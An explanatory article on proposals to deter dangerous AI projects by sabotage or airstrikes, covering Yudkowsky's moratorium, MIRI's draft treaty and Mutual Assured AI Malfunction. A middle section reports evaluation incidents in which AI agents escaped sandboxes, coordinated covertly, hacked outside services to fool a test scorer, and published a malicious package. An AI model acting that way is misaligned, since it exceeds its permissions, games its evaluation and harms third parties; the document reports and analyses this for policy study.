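# Sabotage and preventive strikes as deterrents to reckless AI projects

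## What does it mean to deter an AI project by force?

Deterring an AI project by force means threatening to damage or destroy it if the people behind it pass a stated limit. The means range from tampering with software to bombing data centers. Proponents generally have in mind states threatening other states' projects. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for members of an international moratorium on advanced AI to be willing to bomb a data center that violates it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and data company founder Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff in which rival powers sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Both proposals respond to the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive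 tasks.

### How developers build a frontier AI system

A frontier system, one of the most capable of its day, is essentially a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are numbers called model weights. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Software feeds the network large amounts of text, images and other data, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Refinement needs less computation than pre-training but more human labor. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refinement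 and from giving models more computing time when people use them.

Training an AI model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on storage drives. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on suitable chips, wherever it was trained. A strike during training may set the project back by months. Once someone has copied the finished weights elsewhere, a strike may destroy billions of dollars of hardware and still leave the model intact.

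The chips are in data centers, and the research group Epoch AI tracks the largest ones through satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the biggest site in operation, the New Carlisle campus that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach roughly 2,263 megawatts in 2028. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), also from Epoch AI, estimated the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware.

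A large AI data center is hard to hide. Its chillers and cooling towers are visible in satellite images, and Epoch AI can measure them to estimate the site's power. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 about four times in five. It is harder to tell what the chips are computing, because one campus can run many jobs at once for several customers, and only some of those jobs, or none, may be training a new model.

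Developers put so many chips in one place partly because chips training the same model must keep combining their adjustments to its weights, and slow links leave them idle. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* rejects the usual view that a large run needs one contiguous site, and sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread over data centers near 23 gas power plants, connected by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. An attacker would then face 23 targets instead of one, though all would still be large and immovable. Training on scattered machines over the ordinary internet would be much harder to find, but the largest models that developers had trained this way used about a thousandth of the computation of frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*.

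The cost of building a leading model also limits the work to a few companies, most of them American or Chinese. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Still, the 13 large American sites in Epoch AI's database held only about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025.

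### Two ways one project can endanger everyone else

If the project works and its owner keeps control of the result, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the superintelligence to speed up all later military research. The owner might then find ways to track every missile submarine, locate every mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever a rival fires back. Any of these could strip other nuclear powers of their ability to retaliate, which would give the owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist. An intelligence recursion (fully automated AI research in which AI systems build better AI systems) raises the same fear, because it might turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. None of these weapons exists, and the forecast assumes that the main obstacle is a lack of intelligence, though it could as easily be the need for factories, test ranges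 and time. A rival government could still be alarmed by the forecast without being sure of it.

The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop. Real but limited examples occurred in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own inside virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on such tasks exploited flaws in an internal software server, used it to leave messages for one another, and reached the internet through it. By July 11 they were running their own commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's security alerts flagged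 suspicious activity on July 19, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face a day later. One internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July had not learned how significant this was.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board and more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Fortune's *OpenAI says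 it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its training for that period, that in August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, and that the models had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

The news prompted Anthropic to review its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations, and the company later found a fourth case. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they did not have to escape their test environment. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the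 model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first classed the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that reading. When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way lets the task continue.

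These incidents fall well short of the catastrophe that strategists have in mind. The agents were pursuing test results, and OpenAI was able to shut its agents down once it understood what was happening. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. The incidents matter to the argument about force because the victims were outside the companies running the tests. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI sealed its test computers, and the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

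### The vocabulary of deterrence

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applies textbook deterrence theory to AI. It defines deterrence as "the imposition of costs on some action to make it less attractive." The deterring state sets a red line, the activity that will trigger a response, and attaches a threat to it. For Taiwan, the implicit red line is a Chinese invasion, and the threat is American military intervention and severe economic measures. For the threat to work, the United States must be able to tell that an invasion has begun, and China must think that the United States has the means and the will to respond. China must also expect to lose more than it hopes to gain.

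Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would stall. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm beyond the act's failure, such as economic sanctions that may leave an invader worse off even if it wins the war. Wrecking a rival's training run is denial, while bombing its power grid because it attempted the run would be punishment. MIRI notes that strategists often regard credible denial as the steadier of the two, though it may deter little unless it makes failure close to certain.

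Mutual assured destruction is the most extreme form of deterrence by punishment. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept enough nuclear weapons safe from attack, many of them on submarines, to destroy the other side even after suffering a first strike, so neither could win by attacking. The comparison with AI is loose because nuclear deterrence discouraged the use of weapons that both sides already had, whereas a threat against an AI project is meant to keep a rival from getting the weapon at all.

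An attack on a half-finished training run would be preventive, because the run itself harms nobody while it lasts, unless the system slips out of control. A preventive strike targets a danger that may arise later, while a preemptive strike aims to stop an attack that is about to come. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The usual example of a preemptive strike is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking.

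A few more terms recur in this debate:

- A kinetic attack destroys things physically, with missiles, drones, bombs or explosives. A computer virus that corrupts a training run is not kinetic.
- An escalation ladder is an ordered list of hostile acts from mildest to most severe. A state might start with covert tampering and move to an open cyberattack before it launches a missile, which gives the other side chances to back down.
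- Hardening protects a project against theft, sabotage or bombardment, for example by putting a data center underground.
- Verification means checking, with or without the other side's help, that a state is keeping to a limit. Inspectors who count missiles under an arms treaty are doing verification.

A deterrent threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out. If a government crosses the red line anyway and is attacked, deterrence has failed, even if the strike stops the project. Arguments about attacking AI projects often confuse deterring a project with stopping it, and evidence that an attack would do one is not necessarily evidence that it would do the other. For example, a state might be able to destroy a data center but still fail to dissuade anyone from building the next one.

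### Risk imposed on others

The case for such threats starts from a familiar problem in economics, in which a factory that dumps waste in a river keeps the profit while people downstream bear part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies this reasoning to AI companies, which may underinvest in safety because many of the harms fall on third parties, sometimes in other countries. Governments that fear falling behind face a similar temptation to neglect safety.

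An invented example shows how a state can expect to gain from an AI project that leaves the world worse off. Suppose one of ten states can build a superintelligence at a cost of 10. There is a 90 percent chance that the project succeeds and brings its owner 50, and a 10 percent chance that the owner loses control and each of the ten states loses 100. The owner expects 45 from success, minus 10 for its own share of the possible disaster and 10 for building costs. That leaves an expected profit of 25, so it goes ahead. Each of the other nine states expects to lose 10, so the world's expected net loss is 65. This calculation understates the expected harm because it leaves out what the other states would lose if the owner succeeded and went on to dominate them.

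Inside a country, courts and regulators can make the polluter pay. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that states have no such authority above them. A threat of attack is a crude substitute, and it can work by denial or by punishment. In denial, rivals threaten to disable the project. If they have an 80 percent chance of doing so before it ends in either success or disaster, the owner's expected result drops from a profit of 25 to a loss of 3. In punishment, they threaten a penalty for trying. If an added penalty of 30 were certain, it would turn the profit into a loss of 5. Either way, the owner bears some of the harm it would have pushed onto others.

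Whether the penalty works depends on the owner's own estimate of the risk. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent expects a profit of 38.5, so a penalty of 30 will not stop it. The example also assumes that the threat itself creates no danger, but a missile aimed at a nuclear power's data center endangers people who had no part in the dispute.

None of this reasoning justifies violence by private individuals, and neither proposal endorses it. Yudkowsky addressed his call to governments acting under an international agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote about states and listed terrorists among the dangers their strategy should contain. Private violence also lacks the assurance that deterrence requires. A government can announce a red line, negotiate over it and hold its fire if the other side complies, but someone who sets fire to a data center or attacks a researcher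 can't promise that compliance will prevent further attacks, because no one can hold the next attacker to that promise.

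## What did the call to strike rogue data centers propose?

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little, and he published his alternative in TIME on March 29. He expected that a superhumanly smart AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth. He argued that making such a system safe could easily take 30 years, and that nobody would survive a failed first attempt to try again.

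Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. No government or military would be exempt. He considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and never on text from the internet, but he was willing to drop it if it complicated matters.

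Yudkowsky proposed that if intelligence agencies found a country outside the agreement building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wanted diplomats to state openly that avoiding extinction by AI matters more than avoiding all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

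Building a cluster would cross this red line, even before any training begins. That makes the ban easier to police, since satellites can spot construction, but it would also apply to clusters meant for something harmless. The attackers would follow the ban themselves, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rivals threaten each other's projects while continuing to develop AI.

### A threat that nobody should have to carry out

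Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. On March 31 he denied it, saying that he had meant conventional weapons and still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. The nuclear risk in the TIME article comes from its proposal that the allies bomb the data center even if its owner has nuclear weapons and threatens to use them in reply.

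He illustrated this with a hypothetical in which Britain, the United States and China come to believe that large training runs could annihilate their own populations, and Russia starts building a large cluster. Russia threatens to answer any attack with nuclear weapons and expects the allies to back down. But the allies fear the cluster more than the retaliation, so they bomb it, and Russia must either start a nuclear war or abandon its threat. Neither side wanted this outcome, which came about because Russia misjudged what the allies would do.

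If the allies had made clear before construction began that they would bomb the cluster, Russia could have worked out that it would never run, and that building it would waste billions of dollars and perhaps start a war. Russia would have done better not to build it, and the allies would have had nothing to bomb. Yudkowsky added that the allies should announce their intentions even if they are wrong about AI, because their beliefs would determine whether they attacked.

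This works only if Russia believes the announcement. Yudkowsky blamed both world wars on a lack of clarity about what would make countries fight. That explanation fits 1914, when Britain left Germany unsure whether it would fight, better than 1939. Britain and France had publicly promised to defend Poland five months before Germany invaded, but Hitler doubted they would keep the promise. A promise to bomb a nuclear power is even easier to doubt, because the target could destroy the attacker's cities in return. Russia would have to believe that the allies feared AI more than nuclear war.

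### The charge of brinkmanship

Critics called the policy nuclear brinkmanship, an attempt to make a rival yield by raising the risk of nuclear war. They imagined China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or see its Silicon Valley data centers bombed. The United States would almost certainly refuse, because it would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums from China and others who were watching. It might also speed up its AI work and move it somewhere harder to bomb. China would then have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI might have grown.

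In Yudkowsky's version, by contrast, the demand would come from a group of countries that had already accepted the same limits. The target would have less reason to suspect a grab for advantage and more reason to think the threat was serious. That helps with a small, isolated holdout, but much less with a nuclear-armed one, which is the case in which Yudkowsky was prepared to risk a nuclear exchange.

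Critics also pointed out that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI could first try other measures, such as cutting a holdout country off from chips and trade or spending heavily on safety research. And a policy of bombing suspected clusters would give a hostile AI or a person a way to start a war by faking evidence of a nonexistent cluster. Yudkowsky did not address forgery in the article.

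Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think extinction is. Suppose a cluster has a 95 percent chance of causing extinction, and a strike would remove that danger but carry a 20 percent risk of nuclear war. Even someone who considered nuclear war as bad as extinction would favor the strike. Now suppose the chance of extinction is 10 percent and the strike only halves it, because the owner rebuilds underground. The strike then removes 5 percentage points of extinction risk but still carries a 20 percent risk of nuclear war, which makes sense only to someone who thinks extinction is more than four times as bad as nuclear war. Some people do, because extinction would also rule out all future generations. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that MIRI puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99 percent, while his own figure was below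 25 percent.

The other main objection is that the ban would bind states that never agreed to it. Critics gave the example of Uganda, which might train a model to cure a local disease and be bombed under a treaty it had not signed. Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only their members, and he called an alliance that declares its intent to strike outsiders "extraordinary." But he argued that a ban requiring every country's consent would be impossible, and that one holdout could be enough to kill everyone. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. It is disputed whether that attack delayed an Iraqi bomb and whether such strikes are legal.

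### Which readings of the article were accurate

Critics who understood Yudkowsky to favor bombing data centers in nuclear-armed countries were right, as he confirmed two days after the article appeared. The relevant passage in the article mentions only the allies' nuclear arsenals, so readers had to infer that the country under attack had nuclear weapons too. The strikes presupposed an international agreement that did not exist, so he was not calling for immediate attacks on existing data centers. Readers who claimed that he called for nuclear strikes were wrong.

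Yudkowsky's plan went beyond ordinary treaty enforcement, because the target would not be a party to the treaty. Some defenders replied that he was only describing how states enforce treaties. States sometimes use force against outsiders, but they rarely announce it in a treaty beforehand, and Yudkowsky did not claim that his plan was conventional.

Whether the article was a "call for violence" depends partly on what counts as violence. On March 30 Yudkowsky responded that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had wanted to be honest about what his plan could require. He distinguished lawful force by states from unlawful force by individuals, which he did not endorse. He also wrote that threatening force without having to use it is not very different morally from using it. By that standard, a defender of the plan cannot dismiss the harm airstrikes would do by predicting that none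 will be needed.

### The plan in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, repeated the proposal in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), with more detail on enforcement. They want all computing power that could train or run more powerful AI moved to places where observers from several countries can monitor it. The safest threshold, they suggest, would be eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024, so keeping nine in a garage without international monitoring would be a crime. They would also ban research that reduces the computing power needed for training, because otherwise a small cluster could eventually do what now takes a huge one.

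The book proposes that if a country builds a forbidden data center anyway, a coalition should destroy it with "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes," as quoted in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Sabotage is an addition to the 2023 article's proposal, and it gives governments something to try before airstrikes. The book still accepts the risk of nuclear war. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, the coalition should bomb the data center even if the rogue state threatens nuclear war, because it must not give in to blackmail.

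Alexander defended this as the standard approach to arms control. He argued that accusing Yudkowsky of wanting to start nuclear wars is like accusing opponents of Iran's nuclear program of wanting World War III, because states that enforce such limits must "at least credibly bluff" that they would fight. This defense softens Yudkowsky's proposal, because in his Russian example the allies aren't bluffing, and the danger comes from Russia's belief that they are.

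The reviewer in The Spectator's *The end is nigh* thought the plan would very likely start a global nuclear war, which would kill everyone before AI could. He mocked the assumptions that the great powers would trust one another to keep their commitments and that China would not object if the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 MIRI researchers turned the plan into legal text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Their answer to distrust is to have each side check the other. Training is limited by the number of arithmetic operations it uses:

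| Operations in a training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with the coalition's approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ to train an existing model further | Banned |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. To stop anyone from breaking the limits in secret, members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, even at full speed, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two-thirds a year, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods.

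They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because it would be hard to prove that a project was aiming for superintelligence, they would treat any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build it. This makes the red line clear enough to deter, and it makes the Ugandan example a real possibility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the coalition could approve special training runs for medical purposes, but only members could carry them out.

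A member that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the coalition's call. Members would also have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Inspections would partly address the worry about forged evidence, although a country outside the agreement would have no duty to allow them.

The voting rules weaken this system where it matters most, because an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, must approve each inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore veto an inspection on its own soil. Under an earlier version on the book's companion website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a majority of a 15-member council could order inspections, and no single country could block them. In the newer draft, the United States and China would also each verify compliance independently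 through their own intelligence agencies, and might have to rely on this when checking each other.

Article XII would let a member use force if it had "credible evidence" that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, was working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits. The member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its hardware. Except in emergencies, it would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not use the attack to take territory or topple a government. The agreement's own council would review the attack only afterward, and because that council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

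No member would have to attack anyone, though MIRI explains that all would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against outsiders. Members would promise not to retaliate for a strike that met the conditions. If China signed, it would have agreed in advance not to punish an American strike on a North Korean AI project. China might still break that promise if the strike were near its border, and North Korea, as an outsider, would not be bound by it. Article XII has no special rule for targets with nuclear weapons, the case that caused most of the controversy in 2023.

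Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. They state theirs explicitly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement, and it has to work even on leaders who wrongly think superintelligence would benefit them. A state that left the agreement could still be attacked if it pursued superintelligence. It would also have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel acquired theirs without ever joining. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence must avoid even one such failure. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt their draft.

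### Leaving the punishment to the superintelligence

A more recent proposal would also punish defectors, but without strikes. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, Manheim (2026) calls for a broad public agreement that anyone who breaks a shared rule on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by breaking it. The superintelligence itself would do the punishing. If it shared human values, it would understand treachery, and it would probably have learned of the agreement from its training data. It could then refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or penalize them.

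A government thinking of cheating would have to consider how its system might turn out. A friendly superintelligence would take away whatever the government had gained. One that did not care about human agreements would be too dangerous to build. Manheim argues that even a system that obeyed its makers and ignored everyone else would be disastrous for them, because it could not be trusted.

A government that wants to dominate its rivals may see the third kind as the project's goal. It would try to train the system to be loyal, and if it expected to succeed, it would have little reason to fear punishment. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally," and the agreement would take few resources. It also wouldn't need inspectors to catch the cheater beforehand. But the punishment would come only after someone had built a superintelligence, which Yudkowsky's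 airstrikes are meant to prevent.

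## How is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction meant to work?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which great powers keep developing AI while standing ready to disable any project that comes close to giving one of them superintelligence. MAIM could begin without a treaty or a moratorium. The paper offers it as an alternative to an American "Manhattan Project," in which the government would race to superintelligence and then tell other countries what to do. In *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview with Kevin Frazier of Lawfare, Hendrycks said nobody could run such a project in secret, partly because people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared.

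The argument for MAIM has four steps:

1. A state that is about to build superintelligence threatens its rivals' survival, whether or not it keeps control of the system.
2. Its rivals can disable the project before it succeeds.
3. Every government involved knows this.
4. So no government makes an open bid for dominance, because it expects the bid to fail.

### What a rival would fear

A promise of restraint would do little to reassure a rival. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that Russia would take comfort in an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Nobody could hold the United States to that promise once it had a decisive strategic advantage. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs.)

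The danger of domination depends on how far ahead the leader gets. In a speech reported by Fortune (2025), Schmidt imagined a country about six months behind the United States. That gap would normally be tolerable, but if AI progress suddenly accelerated, the follower might never catch up, so it would have to consider bombing the leader's data centers first. As a rough estimate of the speedup, Hendrycks told Frazier that OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers but, with AI that could do their work, might run 100,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed. Each copy would do 50 years of work in six months, although the copies would have to share chips for their experiments, so actual progress would probably be slower.

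The gap between American and Chinese AI might stay small. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that AI had been advancing at a manageable pace, with China only about six months behind. They thought China could probably steal American models if it wanted to, and could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to retaliate even against a more advanced opponent. A defender of MAIM, commenting below the article, agreed that states would have less reason to attack if they were confident the gap would stay small, but thought an intelligence recursion could widen it.

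Superpowers would have a reason to cooperate over some dangerous AI abilities. Hendrycks does not expect them to sabotage each other over AI that helps design pathogens, because they share an interest in keeping it away from terrorists. AI that could locate nuclear submarines is more likely to provoke an attack.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project a maiming attack. Their escalation ladder begins with espionage, which does no damage but lets the attacker learn what a project is doing and where it is weak. Hendrycks described the American AI industry as "basically an open book." He said China could use an undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack to read almost everything that staff at the leading companies write to each other. He said it could also spy on a few decision makers' phones, or put pressure on Chinese researchers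 through their families in China, though he did not accuse those researchers of spying. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article would also count stealing model weights as a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

The next step up is covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders might tamper with the training data or the model weights, so that the finished model performs poorly and its developers blame their own methods. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, adds cruder methods, such as hiring local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or damage a data center's connection to the power grid. An attacker could also plant malicious code in a model, or merely claim to have done so. The owner might then be afraid to use the model for military work, even if nothing was wrong with it.

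In an overt cyberattack, the attacker no longer tries to hide the damage, and might disable a data center's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Hendrycks stressed attacking the power plant as an alternative to missiles, but shutting one down may not be enough. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centers running when two recent events cut them off from the grid.

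Kinetic attacks on the data center or the plants that power it come next. Hendrycks told Frazier that these would be extremely escalatory and "pretty needless." The top rung is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or turns to the military options it already has for other conflicts. Delaney's version of the ladder includes assassinations of leading researchers and ends with nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would create an electromagnetic pulse that destroys electronics over a wide area. He considers each rung less likely than the one below it.

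Hendrycks and colleagues expect the lower rungs to suffice because today's projects are easy to attack. They depend on huge data centers, poorly protected company networks and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years. Protecting all of these would take time and money that the owner needs for the race. Instead of destroying the project, the attacker may only have to delay it until the owner accepts that the race is not worth winning this way. Whether real attacks could cause enough delay is a separate question.

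Low-level attacks would also be a way to communicate. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that increasingly severe attacks would show a state how seriously its rivals took the danger and that they were willing to go further.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that generally favors deterrence over racing, warns that better surveillance and cybersecurity might make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Deterrence would then rest on missile strikes alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation." Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures meant to keep milder attacks possible.

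### Keeping the standoff stable

An agreed escalation ladder would help governments interpret one another's actions. If China disabled the cooling at an American data center, the United States might take it for the start of a war. It would be less likely to do so if the two governments had already discussed which AI projects would provoke sabotage and what form it would take. They could do this in official talks or in unofficial meetings between experts. Both sides would have to discuss attacks they may be planning, though neither would have to approve of the other's.

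Building data centers and their power plants far from cities is meant to limit the harm an attack would do to civilians. A power plant that supplies both a data center and a city is a bad target, because disabling it would also cut off homes and hospitals. Hendrycks compared the measure to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, which means aiming weapons at military bases rather than cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people, and the victim would have less reason to escalate.

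MAIM's most counterintuitive measure is that states would leave their AI projects open to sabotage instead of hardening them. It is modeled on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defenses against each other's missiles. A good missile defense might have let one side attack without fearing retaliation, so each accepted that the other could hit it. If a state buried its data centers, it would look as if it were preparing a bid for dominance, and rivals might attack before construction was finished.

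Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to computer security. He told Frazier that he was not asking American companies to secure themselves against a superpower's spies. Doing so would take many years and might mean dismissing their Chinese staff, and he thought it would make the standoff less stable. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep model weights away from terrorists. Companies would therefore need security that stops a criminal gang but not Chinese intelligence, which would be difficult to achieve deliberately. It would also be difficult to check, because satellite images could reveal the number of missile defense sites but can't show whether a company has fixed a flaw in its software.

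Chip tracking is meant to keep advanced chips away from people whom threats might not deter, such as terrorists who don't care about their own survival. Hendrycks noted that AI chips cost $30,000 or more each, which makes it practical to control who buys them. Tracking would also let rivals see where computing power was accumulating. Hendrycks and Khoja mention location verification, or checking that chips are where their owners say they are.

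Inspections would let governments see what the chips were being used for, so that they did not have to assume the worst. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. He and his colleagues suggest having AI systems help inspect data centers, since an AI inspector might check for forbidden work without revealing the owner's secrets to a rival's staff. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat (2026) thinks ordinary auditors could already do the inspections if the United States and China gave them comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

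The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty are also a warning that mutual vulnerability lasts only as long as each side prefers it to the alternatives. The United States left the first in 2002 and the second in 2020, and Russia left Open Skies a year later.

Joint off-switches would let governments halt a dangerous project without attacking it. Even one government acting alone would currently struggle to do this at home. Colgan and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. A joint switch would need new equipment and new laws, and each government would have to trust the others not to use it just to hurt a competitor.

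### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through "some years" until states can move to an arrangement they can verify more reliably. In the meantime, Hendrycks expects competition to continue in areas such as robotics, drones and chip manufacturing. He told Frazier that states might accept the development of superintelligence much later, under more agreeable conditions, for instance if several countries took part and shared the benefits.

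The threat of sabotage is supposed to push governments to accept verification. A government that would never volunteer for inspections might accept them if its rivals would otherwise assume the worst and sabotage its data centers. Rivals would also be more willing to sign an agreement if they knew they could disable a project that broke the rules. On this view, espionage and sabotage come first, and inspections gradually reduce the need for them.

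Delaney agrees that whether the standoff lasts would depend on verification. Without it, each side would worry that the other was secretly building superintelligence, so each would feel pressure to build it first. That is a problem at the start, when trust is lowest and states have only spies to check on each other.

### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that rivals' ability to sabotage each other is already creating a standoff, and that governments should preserve and strengthen that standoff. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred the descriptive claim with the normative one. The commenter who defended MAIM conceded that the paper could have been clearer, and explained the difference. As a description, MAIM means that states can watch and cripple large AI projects, and have reason to when they fear the result. As a recommendation, it means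 that states should keep those projects vulnerable even if technology makes them easier to protect or hide.

States have some of the means and habits that the description requires. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies and military cyber units routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. But governments generally treat AI training as a legitimate business and a missile attack on a data center as unthinkable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such norms can change, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. That shows that a MAIM standoff could develop, but not that one already exists. When the paper appeared, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was not yet talking about this sort of thing, which suggests that the shared understanding MAIM depends on was still missing.

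Delaney tried to put a number on the descriptive claim, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | About 60% |
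| All three hold | About 25% |

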